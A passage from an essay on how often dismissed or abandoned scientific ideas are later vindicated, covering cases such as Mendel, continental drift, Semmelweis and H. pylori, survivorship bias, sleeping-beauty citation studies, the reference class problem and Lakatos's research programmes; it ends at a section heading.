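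Mendel's contemporaries may have missed his paper's importance for heredity because they read it as a paper about plant hybrids, the subject given in its title. The historian Robert Olby argued in 1979 that Mendel mainly wanted to know whether hybrids could give rise to new species, and that he was not a Mendelian in the modern sense. Van Dijk, Weissing and Ellis (2018), in *How Mendel's Interest in Inheritance Grew out of Plant Improvement*, trace his interest in inheritance to plant breeding, which puts heredity closer to the centre of his work. Mendel's notes were destroyed, so historians may never settle which account is right.

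A dispute over priority helped make Mendel the founder of genetics. In 1900 Hugo de Vries was the first to publish the rediscovered ratios, mentioning Mendel in a footnote. Carl Correns had reached the same result and, realising he was too late, pointed out that Mendel had beaten them both and had given "exactly the same explanation, as far as that was possible in 1866". Later accounts often dropped that qualification. *We still fail to account for Mendel's observations* argues that nearly all modern accounts of genetics misrepresent his paper.

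Barbara McClintock's case shows how people exaggerate the resistance that a vindicated idea first met. In the 1940s she found that some pieces of maize chromosome can move. When one lands in a pigment gene, it can switch the gene off, and when it leaves, the colour can return, which produces speckled kernels. In the popular version, geneticists dismissed this work when she presented it in 1951 and accepted it only after others found similar mobile elements in bacteria in the late 1960s. She won a Nobel Prize in 1983.

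The historian Nathaniel Comfort, who studied Barbara McClintock's research notes, found that maize geneticists accepted fairly quickly that some genetic elements move. They doubted her larger theory, that these elements control genes in an orderly way as a plant develops. That theory mattered more to her than the movement did, and biologists have not accepted it in the form she gave it. The Nobel committee honoured her for discovering the mobile elements, and popular accounts then mistook the doubts about her larger theory for doubts about that discovery. What Olazaran calls the "official" history of perceptrons exaggerates in a similar way, by turning a gradual loss of support into a single decisive blow.

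### How the standard changes the count

How many ideas count as vindicated depends on how much of an idea must survive. If one surviving component is enough, all seven ideas discussed in this section qualify (perceptrons, drift, inverse probability, the 1935 paper, phlogiston, Mendel's ratios and McClintock's controlling elements). If the central claim must survive in the form its supporters gave it, only perceptrons, drift and Mendel's ratios clearly qualify. If every component must survive, none do, since even Mendel's rule that different traits are inherited independently fails for genes close together on a chromosome. The rate is therefore 100, 43 or 0 per cent, depending on the standard, but these are famous cases and cannot show how often ideas return.

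The loosest standard is too loose because it would count alchemy as vindicated. Alchemists wanted to turn other metals into gold, and in 1980 scientists in California turned bismuth into gold with a particle accelerator. The problem and the predicted result both survived, but the success owed nothing to alchemy. Requiring every component to survive is too strict, because researchers nearly always improve an idea when they return to it.

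A reasonable rule for counting an idea as vindicated is that its central claim or method must survive and contribute to the later success. The description of the idea should also come from what its supporters wrote before the field dropped it, because almost any idea looks vindicated when restated vaguely enough. By this rule, neural networks, drift and Bayesian statistics still count as at least partially vindicated. Phlogiston would count only if its central claim were restated in terms of energy, a concept physicists worked out decades after most chemists had given up phlogiston.

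## Survivorship bias in stories of vindicated outsiders

People remember perceptrons, continental drift and Mendel's ratios largely because they succeeded. Most dismissed ideas have no story of later success, so judging all dismissed ideas by the famous ones is survivorship bias. Dismissed ideas here include both those that never had a following and those that scientists took up and then abandoned, because the popular stories mix the two.

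### The appeal to Wegener

People with unpopular theories often point out that experts dismissed Wegener too. Science or Not's *Persecuted prophets and maligned mavericks* (2012) calls this the Galileo gambit and lists Pasteur and Semmelweis among its other stock heroes. Written out, the argument runs:

1. Experts dismissed Wegener's theory.
2. Wegener's theory was right.
3. So experts sometimes dismiss theories that are right.
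4. Experts dismiss theory X.
5. So theory X is probably right.

The first premise is true of American geologists, and the second is true of Wegener's central claim, though not of the forces he proposed. Step 3 follows from them. The argument fails at step 5. As Carl Sagan pointed out, people laughed at Columbus and the Wright brothers, but "they also laughed at Bozo the Clown". Justifying "probably" requires knowing what share of dismissed theories are right, and a single case shows only that the share is above zero.

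Wegener's case shows that theory X might be right despite being dismissed, but it shows the same for every other dismissed theory, so it gives no reason to spend time on X in particular. A resemblance to Wegener's theory helps only if the shared feature is more common among dismissed theories that are right than among those that are wrong. Good evidence that the rival theory has failed might be such a feature, but ridicule isn't, since right and wrong theories both attract it.

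### A thousand dismissed ideas

Famous cases can badly mislead people about how often dismissed ideas turn out to be right. Suppose that experts dismiss 1,000 ideas, of which 20 are right, and that half of the right ideas become famous but only 0.5 per cent of the wrong ones do. About two-thirds of the famous ideas would then be right, compared with 2 per cent of all the dismissed ideas.

| | Right | Wrong | Share that are right |
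|---|---|---|---|
| Dismissed ideas | 20 | 980 | 2% |
| Famous stories | 10 | about 5 | about 67% |

Someone who knew only the stories would think that dismissed ideas are usually right, because people retell stories about right ideas more often than stories about wrong ones. If 20 of 1,000 dismissed ideas are right, and a right idea is 100 times as likely to become famous as a wrong one, then right ideas will outnumber wrong ones by about 2 to 1 among those that become famous.

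To correct for this, a reader would have to divide the odds among the stories by how many times likelier right ideas are than wrong ones to become famous, and nobody knows that number. If two thirds of the stories concern right ideas, the true share is about 17 per cent if right ideas are 10 times as likely to become famous, and about 0.2 per cent if they are 1,000 times as likely.

Impressions that outsiders are rarely vindicated are no more reliable than impressions that they often are. A physicist's blog post, *They laughed at Galileo* (2008), says that ridiculed outsiders are practically never vindicated and that Wegener may be the only modern case, but the physicist admits to knowing almost nothing about Wegener.

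### Ideas that stayed dismissed

In 1903 the respected French physicist René Blondlot announced N-rays, which supposedly came from hot wires, sunlit bricks and human bodies and made a faintly lit surface look slightly brighter. Scientists published hundreds of papers on them, and at one time about half confirmed his results. The American physicist Robert Wood then visited Blondlot's darkened laboratory and secretly pocketed the prism that was supposedly bending the rays, but Blondlot's readings stayed the same.

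Polywater also had eminent supporters, including the British physicist J. D. Bernal, who called it the most important physical-chemical discovery of the century. *‘Pathological Science’ is not Scientific Misconduct* (Bauer, 2002) defends the people involved in both episodes. Blondlot had earlier won praise for measuring the speed of X-rays by the same method of judging brightness by eye, and the impurities in polywater were too slight for the instruments of the time to detect. Both ideas were still wrong, so competent supporters and standard methods don't guarantee that an idea will last.

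The psychiatrist Immanuel Velikovsky fits the image of the persecuted outsider better. In *Worlds in Collision* (1950), he claimed that Jupiter had ejected Venus as a comet, which passed close to the Earth around 1500 BC and caused the plagues of Exodus. Some astronomers threatened to boycott his publisher's textbooks, and the publisher gave up the book although it was a bestseller. Velikovsky also correctly predicted that Venus would be hot. The astronomers behaved badly, but they were right to reject his theory, because Venus could not have settled into its nearly circular orbit in so short a time.

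The expanding Earth theory is the closest comparison with Wegener's theory of continental drift because it tried to answer the same question. Its supporters thought that the continents had once covered the whole of a smaller planet and had separated as it grew. *The Earth expansion theory* (Sudiro, 2014) describes it as one of several alternatives that geologists debated in the first half of the twentieth century, when the theory of a shrinking Earth was failing. Like drift, it explained the matching coastlines but had no good mechanism.

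It had a much worse problem with physics, though. Continents and their submerged edges cover about 40 per cent of the Earth's surface. If they had once covered all of it, the Earth would have had about 63 per cent of today's radius and a quarter of today's volume. Either it has gained three quarters of its present mass since then, or it was once nearly twice as dense as lead. Satellite measurements that could detect growth of well under a millimetre a year show none.

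The expanding Earth theory still has some supporters. *An expanding Earth*, a reply to Sudiro, calls the idea "very much alive", and *The Earth expansion theory* describes believers who expect a revolution in physics to supply the missing explanation. SERC's *Climate change fallacies handout* illustrates the Galileo gambit with an invented believer in the theory who compares himself to Wegener. In 1930, a geologist looking for dismissed ideas that explained the coastlines but lacked a mechanism would have found both continental drift and the expanding Earth.

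### Langmuir's signs of pathological science

The American chemist Irving Langmuir thought such errors had recognisable symptoms. He had a stake in the subject, since leading chemists had preferred his theory of how gases stick to surfaces to Polanyi's. *Pathological Science*, a 1953 talk that his former laboratory later printed as a report (Langmuir, 1968), gave six signs of "the science of things that aren't so". N-rays show all six, but continental drift also showed several.

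| Langmuir's sign | N-rays | Continental drift, about 1930 |
|---|---|---|
| The effect does not depend on the strength of its cause | Yes: ten bricks worked no better than one | Does not apply |
| The effect is barely detectable | Yes | Yes, for the movement of Greenland |
| Supporters claim great accuracy | Yes: a tenth of a millimetre, using slits 2 millimetres wide | Partly: Wegener calculated speeds from crude observations |
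| The theory is fantastic and contrary to experience | Yes | Yes, to most American geologists |
| Supporters meet criticism with improvised excuses | Yes | Arguably: Holmes conceded that such ideas were invented to fit the requirements |
| Support rises to about half, then fades away | Yes | It was fading in America, but later recovered |

Bauer adds successes from other fields. Particle physicists use computers to extract faint signals from noise, and modern cosmology is as fantastic as anything on Langmuir's list. The signs also fit the discovery of prions, misfolded proteins that cause disease, for which Stanley Prusiner won a Nobel Prize. Bauer's example of the great accuracy claimed for atomic clocks is less convincing, because physicists can check one clock against another. Claimed accuracy is suspicious only when the apparatus could not achieve it, as with Blondlot's slits.

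The signs are therefore poor at separating wrong ideas from right ones that look strange, and the last one is visible only afterwards. Langmuir's own stories include a better test, which is to hide from observers whether the supposed cause is present. This doesn't require judging whether the theory is plausible. In 1929 he visited a laboratory at Columbia University where Arthur Barnes was counting flashes of light on a screen. Barnes reported that the count changed sharply when a voltage changed by a hundredth of a volt. Langmuir asked the assistant to set different voltages without telling Barnes, and the counts were no longer related to the voltage. Wood had done much the same by removing the prism.

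Even this test can mislead if people run it only once. Fred Allison claimed to identify chemicals from tiny delays in flashes of light, and he once correctly identified twenty or thirty solutions that colleagues had secretly labelled. The chemist Wendell Latimer used the method to announce a new form of hydrogen. Latimer could never repeat the result, and Allison's effect turned out not to exist.

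### Semmelweis and handwashing

As with McClintock, popular accounts exaggerate the resistance that Ignaz Semmelweis met. In 1847 Semmelweis, a Hungarian doctor in Vienna, made doctors who had been dissecting corpses wash their hands in a chlorine solution before examining women in labour. The death rate in his maternity clinic fell from about 11 per cent in 1846 to just over 1 per cent in 1848. National Geographic's *‘Wash your hands’ was once controversial medical advice* follows the usual version, in which he explained this to Vienna's doctors in 1850 and the medical community rejected it.

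In fact, Semmelweis's ideas had a mixed reception. Sacred Bovines, a series on myths in the history of science, reports that many colleagues started washing their hands immediately and that the practice spread through England and much of Germany. Semmelweis also made his ideas harder to assess. The New York Review of Books notes that he did not write up his findings and left friends to spread the news. His book appeared only in 1861.

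Scholars still disagree about why doctors resisted Semmelweis's findings. Uppsala University's *Why did doctors refuse to wash their hands?* (2025) describes a study arguing that the evidence was strong enough to justify accepting the findings, but that doctors resisted them because they did not fit accepted thinking. *Shattering the Myth of Semmelweis* (2022) argues that he was a worse reasoner than philosophers suppose when they treat him as a model of good reasoning, which makes the resistance less puzzling.

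These views are easier to reconcile if we separate the practice from the theory. The death rates were strong evidence for washing, but much weaker evidence for his claim that decaying matter caused every case of the disease. A doctor could reasonably doubt the theory, but that was a poor reason not to wash. Women died because of this failure, though it was smaller than the one in the legend.

The Semmelweis legend may have lasted because it teaches a useful lesson. In *Searching for Semmelweis*, Lerner recalls that his father, who gave him a book about Semmelweis, probably valued its lesson about fighting for what you think is right. The story would teach that lesson less well if many colleagues agreed with Semmelweis.

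### The bacterium that causes ulcers

Barry Marshall and Robin Warren, two Australian doctors, showed that the bacterium *Helicobacter pylori* causes most stomach and duodenal ulcers. According to *The Doctor Who Drank Infectious Broth* (Weintraub, 2010), the medical elite was wrong about ulcers and "didn't want to hear otherwise". The physician Kimball Atwood argues instead that researchers tested and accepted the hypothesis at a normal pace.

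The chronology in *Ulcers and Bacteria I* (Thagard, 1997) mostly supports Atwood. Marshall and Warren first grew the bacterium in April 1982, and by October they had found it in all 13 patients with duodenal ulcers in a study of 100 people. An Australian conference turned down Marshall's report in 1983, although it accepted 59 of 67 submissions. But *The Lancet* published the findings in 1983 and 1984, and bacteriologists quickly confirmed that the organism existed.

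Marshall's best-known experiment did not show that the bacteria cause ulcers, though people often suppose it did. He drank a culture of them and developed gastritis, an inflammation of the stomach, but no ulcer. Better evidence came from a trial that he and his colleagues published in 1988. Within a year, ulcers returned in 84 per cent of the patients who still had the bacterium and 21 per cent of those who did not. Critics suggested that bismuth, one of the drugs in the trial, might be healing ulcers without killing the bacteria. In 1993 Austrian researchers left it out, and antibiotics still cut recurrence from 85 per cent to 2 per cent. An expert panel of the US National Institutes of Health recommended antibiotics in February 1994.

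That was twelve years after the first culture and six after the first strong trial, which is not slow for overturning the accepted cause of a common disease. Doctors also had reasons to doubt that bacteria caused ulcers. In Science-Based Medicine's *H. pylori, Plausibility, and Greek Tragedy*, Atwood points out that acid-reducing drugs healed more than 90 per cent of ulcers, while a placebo healed about 30 per cent. The ulcers usually came back, though, so the acid theory was never a complete explanation.

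### Right ideas that nobody revived

Famous stories make the share of dismissed ideas that were right look far too high, but survivorship bias can also make it look too low. In the invented example, ten of the twenty right ideas never became famous. If nobody ever revived those ten, a historian who counted every vindication would find ten among the 1,000 dismissed ideas and put the share that were right at 1 per cent, half the true figure. Bibliometric studies of delayed recognition also miss right ideas that were never revived, because they can only count papers that somebody eventually noticed.

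John Lykoudis, a Greek general practitioner, nearly disappeared in this way. In 1958 he concluded that an infection causes ulcers, and he developed a pill containing three antibacterial drugs. He claimed to have treated 30,000 patients with almost complete success. The *Journal of the American Medical Association* rejected his paper in 1966. The next year he asked the Greek government to test the pill on 50 patients and give another 50 the standard treatment, and it refused. A medical disciplinary committee fined him in 1968. He died in 1980, two years before Marshall and Warren grew the bacterium, and without their work he would probably be regarded as a quack.

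Atwood thinks Lykoudis was treated unfairly but that his case was weak, because he never identified the bacterium. Nobody could have identified it much earlier than Marshall and Warren did. Doctors needed flexible endoscopes, which became widely available in the late 1970s, to take samples safely from living patients' stomachs. Bacteriologists also needed new ways to grow delicate organisms, and even then Marshall and Warren's first 34 attempts to culture the bacterium failed. The 35th succeeded because the laboratory left the culture alone over an Easter holiday.

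These made it possible to find the bacterium, but a trial of the pill needed neither, because doctors could already see ulcers on X-rays. The government had good reason not to approve the pill based on testimonials, but much less reason to refuse a trial with 100 patients.

But people with worthless treatments ask for trials too. Atwood compares Lykoudis with Nicholas Gonzalez, an American doctor who also relied on testimonials and wanted a test of his cancer regimen. When researchers eventually compared it with chemotherapy for pancreatic cancer, patients who chose the regimen lived for a median of 4.3 months, compared with 14 months for those who chose chemotherapy.

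Hook argues in *Scientific Dissent* that scientists usually have good reasons for dismissing minority claims, even in the rare cases when the claims prove correct. He may be right about the reasons, but nobody can tell from known cases how rarely scientists dismiss correct claims. Lykoudis's story is known today mainly because others later proved him right and Marshall included it in a book about earlier sightings of *Helicobacter pylori*.

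### Alexander's case for unreliable thinkers

If a few dismissed ideas are valuable enough, it may be worth putting up with many bad ones. In *Rule Thinkers In, Not Out*, Alexander (2019) imagines a box that produces scientific hypotheses. Half are false and the other half are as important as relativity. He thinks the box would be the most valuable object in the world, and would still be very valuable if only one hypothesis in a thousand were true. He applies the same reasoning to original thinkers. Newton searched the Bible for hidden codes and Linus Pauling thought vitamin C cured everything, but others could use their good ideas and ignore the rest. Alexander concludes that one important new idea should be enough to make a thinker worth reading.

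This is a better argument than the Galileo gambit because it requires one real success first. But Alexander's examples are also all people who succeeded. They show that geniuses often have bad ideas, but they are little evidence of what share of people with bad ideas are geniuses.

The argument also depends on tests taking few resources. If 2 per cent of a group of ideas are right, finding one takes about 50 tests on average, so the search is worthwhile only if a right idea is worth more than the resources those tests use. Physicists could ignore Newton's Bible codes with no effort, but testing Pauling's claims about vitamin C and cancer took two controlled trials at the Mayo Clinic, both with negative results.

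The main objection to *Rule Thinkers In, Not Out* came in a comment from someone who had used the same argument to recommend an unreliable thinker and regretted it. The commenter argued that communities need to know whose claims they can build on without rechecking everything, and that criticism of bad reasoning helps them find out. They added that some thinkers mislead people deliberately, and that a group that shares warnings can spot this more easily than one reader can. The commenter later wrote that they would no longer put the objection the same way.

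Alexander mostly agreed. He said he had been thinking of books, and that people are worse at filtering out bad ideas when they meet a charismatic person. He still thought the advice did more good than harm. That seems right for people choosing what to read, since they mostly risk their own time. The argument is weaker for someone recommending a thinker to others, who may not be able to tell the good ideas from the bad.

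## How often dropped ideas come back

Stories of vindicated outsiders cannot show how often dropped ideas return, because they leave out most of the failures. Bibliometricians include the failures in their counts, but they count papers rather than ideas. They look for "sleeping beauties", papers that are rarely cited for years and then cited often, and most of these were neglected rather than abandoned. Their counts are still the best available evidence on how often scientists return to old work.

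### Counting sleeping beauties

Van Raan (2004), in *Sleeping Beauties in science*, introduced the term and made the first large count, using a database of about 20 million articles. The definition has three parts and ignores authors' citations of their own work:

- **Depth of sleep.** In a deep sleep, a paper receives at most one citation a year on average. In a less deep sleep, it receives between one and two.
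- **Length of sleep.** The sleep starts at publication and lasts between five and ten years.
- **Awakening.** A paper wakes if it receives more than 20 citations in the four years after the sleep.

Van Raan studied "sleeping beauties", papers that are rarely cited for years and then start to be cited often. Of about a million articles published in 1988, 48, or about 0.005 per cent, fit this pattern after ten years of "deep sleep", when they were hardly cited at all. Another 311 did so after a less deep sleep. Van Raan estimated that looser thresholds would yield between 100 and 1,000 sleeping beauties a year, or 0.01 to 0.1 per cent. Works in Progress gives the rate in this study as about 0.01 per cent, which is the bottom of that range.

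Awakenings are much rarer after long sleeps than after short ones. The number of sleeping beauties is proportional to s to the power −2.7, where s is the length of the sleep, so doubling the sleep divides the number by about 6.5.

The chance that a dormant paper will wake, given how long it has already slept, can be calculated for physics from the counts in van Raan (2015), *Dormitory of Physical and Engineering Sciences*. About 1.5 million physics papers received at most one citation a year for their first five years, and 1,801 of them (0.12 per cent) went on to average at least five a year over the next ten. Among papers that had slept for ten years, 389 out of about a million (0.04 per cent) woke. Requiring ten citations a year instead of five cuts the 389 to 41, and requiring 20 cuts it to 7.

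The rate in medicine is similar. Van Raan, Winnink and Bornmann (2019), in *The occurrence of 'Sleeping Beauty' publications in medical research*, found about 4.3 million papers that slept for five years, of which 5,247, or about 1 in 800, woke. Of the papers published in 2000 that woke, 57 per cent ended up in the most-cited tenth of that year's medical papers.

A year before van Raan's first count, *Better late than never*, by Glänzel, Schlemmer and Thijs, tracked citations to about 450,000 papers published in 1980. By 2000, a quarter of all the papers had more than 15 citations, compared with 0.3 per cent of those uncited in their first five years.

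These counts leave out good work that nobody has revived, so the low rates do not show that most long-ignored papers have little to offer. To estimate how much of this work exists, someone would have to test the claims in a random sample of dormant papers, which nobody seems to have done.

### The beauty coefficient

Ke, Ferrara and colleagues (2015), in *Defining and Identifying Sleeping Beauties in Science*, wanted a measure that did not depend on chosen thresholds. Their beauty coefficient, B, compares a paper's citations with a straight line drawn from its year of publication to its best year. Let cₜ be the number of citations t years after publication, and let m be the year in which citations peak. Then

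B = Σ [c₀ + (cₘ − c₀) × t/m − cₜ] / max(1, cₜ), summed from t = 0 to t = m

The fraction is the gap between the line and the actual citations in year t, divided by the number of citations that year, or by 1 if there were none.

Suppose that nobody cites a paper in years 0 to 9 and ten papers cite it in year 10. The line rises by one citation a year, so the gap is 0 in year 0, 1 in year 1 and so on up to 9 in year 9, then 0 again in year 10. B is 1 + 2 + … + 9 = 45. A paper whose citations had followed the line would score 0. Dividing by each year's citations greatly lowers the score of a paper that is cited early. If two papers a year had cited the first paper in years 1 to 9, its score would be 13.5 instead of 45.

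Ke and colleagues calculated B for 22,379,244 papers from more than a century of science. The highest score, 11,600, went to Herbert Freundlich's 1906 paper on adsorption, whose citations took off in 2002. The Einstein-Podolsky-Rosen paper ranked fourteenth. Most papers scored low, but no natural gap separated sleeping beauties from ordinary papers. Ke and colleagues concluded that delayed recognition is not exceptional.

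According to Works in Progress, this raises van Raan's estimate at least 100-fold. That comparison requires a cut-off, and Ke and colleagues deliberately set none. They report that the top 1 per cent of papers scored above about 33, but that percentage is fixed by definition, so it can't show how common strong awakenings are. The top 1 per cent would also include the paper in the example above, which had only ten citations in its best year. Ke and colleagues also excluded uncited papers, which made up about 12.8 million of the 35.2 million in the database. The two studies disagree less than their conclusions suggest, since van Raan had also described a continuous range in 2004. Strong awakenings after long sleeps are rare, and mild ones are fairly common.

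More recent work has mostly applied the coefficient instead of replacing it. *Recent Advances in Text Analysis*, a 2024 review, uses it to identify sleeping beauties in statistics, including the 1996 paper that introduced the lasso, a method for selecting a few useful variables from many. *Opening Knowledge Gaps Drives Scientific Progress* (2025) also uses the coefficient, and again leaves out papers without citations.

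### Where the new readers come from

Neglected papers are often rediscovered by researchers in other disciplines. About 80 per cent of the thousand highest-scoring papers received at least three quarters of their citations from outside their own discipline. In 1977, for example, the anthropologist Wayne Zachary published a study of how a small social group split in two. Hardly anyone noticed it for about 30 years, until physicists and computer scientists started using his data to test programs that find communities in networks.

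Miura, Asatani and Sakata (2021) seem to contradict this in *Large-scale analysis of delayed recognition using sleeping beauty and the prince*. They searched 73 million papers for sleeping beauties and for each one's "prince", the paper that brought it to wider notice. In the pairs with the most impact, both papers tended to be in the same field. But Miura and colleagues looked at one prince for each paper, whereas Ke and colleagues looked at everyone who cited it. Someone close to the original subject may rediscover a paper that many outsiders then cite.

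Miura and colleagues also tested whether an unusual link between fields could predict which citation would revive interest in a paper, and found that it could not. This is discouraging for anyone who hopes to use citation data alone to predict which neglected papers will be rediscovered.

### What citations miss

Scientists can use an idea constantly without citing the paper it came from. In 1901 the statistician Karl Pearson described what became principal component analysis, which summarises many measurements with a few combined ones. His paper scores 3,978 and appears to have been little cited until 2002. But as Works in Progress points out, by then every basic statistics course taught the method, and psychologists and palaeontologists had long relied on it. Ronald Fisher's exact test, the subject of a 1922 paper, and the Monte Carlo method, which uses random sampling in calculations and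 was the subject of a 1949 paper, were also in constant use before those papers were much cited.

Incomplete databases can create the same illusion. A paper on statistical models for psychologists looked delayed in a study by Glänzel and colleagues because their database covered the natural sciences. Social scientists had been citing the paper since 1981, eventually more than 2,000 times.

Citations do not show that a paper is right, as the Einstein-Podolsky-Rosen paper illustrates. Burrell (2005), in *Are "sleeping beauties" to be expected?*, suggests that an awakening could be due to chance. Chance may explain mild cases, but it can hardly explain the extreme ones. When Ke and colleagues randomly reshuffled the citations among physics papers, the highest score was 30, while a 1951 physics paper scored 1,722 with its real citations.

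The choice of definition can also determine whether a paper counts as a case of delayed recognition. Eugene Garfield, who founded the Science Citation Index, published a paper on delayed recognition in 1980. In *Forsaking your own*, Mir and Ausloos (2025) found that other researchers cited it only 10 times in its first 25 years, then 20 times between 2007 and 2010. This makes it a sleeping beauty by van Raan's criteria but not by Garfield's own, partly because Garfield counted self-citations and had cited the paper 16 times himself by 1990.

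A more serious problem is that both measures can miss the revival of an abandoned idea. Papers on such ideas usually attract attention early, lose it, and regain it if the idea revives. Van Raan's criteria exclude these papers because they were not ignored at first. The beauty coefficient counts citations only up to the year a paper was cited most, so it misses any revival that stays below the first peak. A paper with ten citations in its third year, none for the next twenty years, and nine every year after that would get the same score as if it had never revived.

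### Manuscripts that leading journals rejected

Rejected manuscripts are closer to ideas that someone considered and turned down. Kyle Siler, Kirby Lee and Lisa Bero followed 1,008 manuscripts submitted in 2003 and 2004 to three leading medical journals, which *In This Issue* (2015) names as *Annals of Internal Medicine*, *The BMJ* and *The Lancet*. The journals accepted 62. According to Physics Today's *Journal rejection doesn't imply lack of article importance*, 757 of the 946 rejected manuscripts later appeared elsewhere. The accepted papers received more citations on average, but the three journals had rejected all 14 of the most cited papers, 12 of them without sending them to reviewers.

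This is weaker evidence against the editors than it sounds, because 92 per cent of the manuscripts that were eventually published had been rejected. If the editors had chosen at random, they would still have rejected all 14 of the most cited about one time in three. The editors did better than chance on average, but they failed to spot the best papers, or at least the most cited ones.

We can learn little about abandonment from this study, because the researchers did not give up on their manuscripts. Four in five rejected manuscripts "came back" by being published in another journal, some probably after improvements, but only because rejection by one journal is such a small setback.

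### A random sample of past theories

Philosophers have a similar dispute about whole theories. As the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Realism and Theory Change in Science* explains, the "pessimistic induction" is the argument that because scientists have abandoned many successful theories as false, they will probably abandon today's theories too. Supporters often cite Larry Laudan's 1981 list of twelve abandoned theories and entities, including phlogiston and the ether.

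Mizrahi (2012), in *The Pessimistic Induction*, called this a fallacious generalisation. Laudan picked his examples to make a point, so they cannot show what share of theories scientists have abandoned. To sample at random instead, Mizrahi, in *The History of Science as a Graveyard of Theories*, searched two scientific dictionaries and a companion to the history of science for theories and theoretical entities, and drew 40 of the 1,046 entries at random. By Mizrahi's count, scientists still accept 32 of the 40, have abandoned three and are debating five.

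The principle is right, but the sample is less convincing. Dictionaries of physics and chemistry include some abandoned ideas, but they mainly explain current science, so an abandoned idea was less likely to get in, which is survivorship bias again. Two of the classifications are also doubtful. "Jumping genes" are on the debated list, although McClintock won a Nobel Prize for discovering them. Epigenesis is on the abandoned list, although modern biologists accept its claim that an embryo's parts form gradually instead of growing from a tiny ready-made body.

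Mizrahi's further evidence is weaker. In one test, Mizrahi found 32 currently accepted entities in 50 random search results from life-science journals, and compared that number with the twelve items on Laudan's list. But Laudan could have made the list any length, so the comparison doesn't measure the share of theories that scientists have dropped.

Random sampling would give a better estimate of how often dropped ideas return if the sample came from old reference works. A historian could draw 200 theories from handbooks printed around 1930, find out which ones most scientists had dropped by 1960, and count how many of those have since returned. The handbooks would include ideas that later failed, because their editors didn't yet know which ideas would fail.

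### Revivals of whole topics

Nobody seems to have measured how often whole topics revive, though several studies track how they rise and fall. *Trends in condensed matter physics* (2012) found that topics with few applications spread within a few years, then declined exponentially over decades. *Quantifying the rise and fall of scientific fields* (2021) uses 1.45 million articles to look for common stages in the development of 175 fields.

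*The zbMATH Open Knowledge Graph* (2026) comes closest to measuring how often dropped ideas come back. It describes a database of mathematical research covering centuries and proposes using the database to find ideas that declined and later reappeared. As an illustration, it plots publications per decade in probability and in logic. Historians could use these plots to find episodes to examine, but the plots do not give a revival rate. Probability is also far too broad a category, since interest in it could stay level while most of the ideas within it changed.

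Sleeping papers are a poor proxy for sleeping topics. *Sleeping Beauties Cited in Patents* (2016) describes one sleeping paper whose whole topic attracted little interest and another whose topic was already active. Only the first could be part of a topic's revival. Van Raan's most extreme case seems to be of the first kind. In 1986, Larry Romans published a paper on supergravity, a theory that combines gravity with a proposed symmetry between particles. Nobody cited it for ten years, and interest in the whole subject was low. Joseph Polchinski then came across the phenomenon Romans had described, this time in string theory. A colleague remembered Romans's paper, and it received 64 citations in four years.

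### Choosing the reference class

Every dropped idea belongs to many groups, and each group can have a different base rate. This is the reference class problem. The studies above give rates from a few thousandths of one per cent to 80 per cent:

| Group counted | What counts as coming back | Share |
|---|---|---|
| All articles published in 1988 | Waking after ten years of deep sleep | 0.005% |
| Physics papers that slept for ten years | At least five citations a year for the next ten years | 0.04% |
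| Medical papers that slept for five years | At least five citations a year for the next five years | 0.12% |
| Manuscripts that three medical journals rejected | Being among the 14 most cited | 1.5% |
| The same manuscripts | Publication elsewhere | 80% |
| Abandoned research programmes | Vindication | Unknown |

The table varies both the group and the standard of success, so here is an invented example in which only the group varies. Suppose that over fifty years a field produces 100,000 papers containing 500 serious proposals, meaning ideas with enough argument or evidence for other researchers to examine. Twenty of the proposals grow into programmes with a community of researchers, most of whom later leave while the question is still open. Four of the twenty are eventually vindicated. The rate of vindication is 0.004 per cent of papers, 0.8 per cent of serious proposals, or 20 per cent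 of abandoned programmes.

In practice, a larger group would also include more successes, because some vindicated ideas, like Mendel's, never had a community. But the number of successes would grow much more slowly than the number of papers, since most papers report routine results that nobody would think of reviving.

A funder deciding whether to revive an abandoned programme should estimate its chances from the smallest of these groups. A number of researchers have already spent years on the programme, which isn't true of most papers. The tiny rates for sleeping beauties therefore far understate its chances, though nobody knows by how much.

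Narrower groups resemble the case at hand more closely but contain fewer examples. If 4 of 20 abandoned programmes had been vindicated, the underlying rate could plausibly be anywhere from about 6 to 44 per cent. Adding programmes from other sciences or earlier centuries would narrow that range, but those programmes may differ too much to be useful. *Global and Local Pessimistic Meta-Inductions* records a similar objection to the pessimistic induction, that past theories differ in relevant ways from current ones.

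It is also easy to bias the rate by choosing a group of ideas known to include a vindicated one. Around 1930, geologists could explain the matching fossils and coastlines by sunken continents, narrow land links, continental drift or an expanding Earth. Only drift was vindicated, but a rate of 25 per cent would mean little, because people choose this example for drift's later success. A fair count has to fix its list before looking at the outcomes. Someone could list nearly all the dropped alignment agendas, but most were dropped too recently for the count to show much about vindication.

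## Lakatos's progressive and degenerating research programmes

A base rate treats every idea in a group alike, so someone has to examine each idea's record to tell them apart. The best-known proposal for how to do this comes from Imre Lakatos (1922–1974), a Hungarian-born philosopher who taught at the London School of Economics. Lakatos judged a line of research by whether it kept predicting new facts and whether some of those predictions came true. A funder could apply this standard to a dropped idea without knowing whether it will later be vindicated. Philosophers have argued for fifty years about whether the resulting judgment gives anyone a reason to act.

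### The hard core and the protective belt

Karl Popper, whose department Lakatos joined in 1960, thought scientists should reject a theory once observations contradict it. Lakatos replied that the best scientists often break this rule and are right to do so. If the Earth moves round the Sun, as Copernicus claimed in 1543, nearby stars should appear to shift slightly against distant ones over the year. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Imre Lakatos* (2016), nobody detected this shift until 1838, long after astronomers had accepted that the Earth moves.

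This kind of persistence is logically consistent. Newton's laws of motion and gravitation predict where Mars will be tonight only when combined with the masses, positions and speeds of the bodies involved. If a theory H and some extra assumptions A together imply an observation O, and O does not occur, then H and A cannot both be true. Either could be false, so scientists may keep H and change A.

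Lakatos called H the "hard core" and A the "protective belt". A research programme is a series of theories that share a hard core and differ in their belts. It also has a "positive heuristic", a partly worked-out plan for improving the belt. *Criticism and the Methodology of Scientific Research Programmes* (Lakatos, 1968) uses Newton as its model case. Newton first calculated the orbit of one point-like planet around a fixed sun. He knew this was false, because his own third law requires the planet to pull on the sun. So he let both bodies move, then added more planets, turned the points into balls, and finally let the planets pull on one another. He made the early changes because he could see what was wrong with each model and what to fix next, not because of awkward observations.

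Lakatos thought that scientists decide to protect the hard core. Allan (2016), in *Imre Lakatos*, objects that this is bad history, citing the philosopher Alan Musgrave's study of the Newtonians. In 1747, for example, Alexis Clairaut proposed adding a term to the law of gravitation because the Moon's orbit did not fit it. He withdrew the proposal when a more careful calculation removed the discrepancy. Allan adds that Lakatos himself admitted a programme's hard core can be identified only with hindsight. But a funder needs to know which claims are central before deciding whether a programme has kept them.

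### Progress and degeneration

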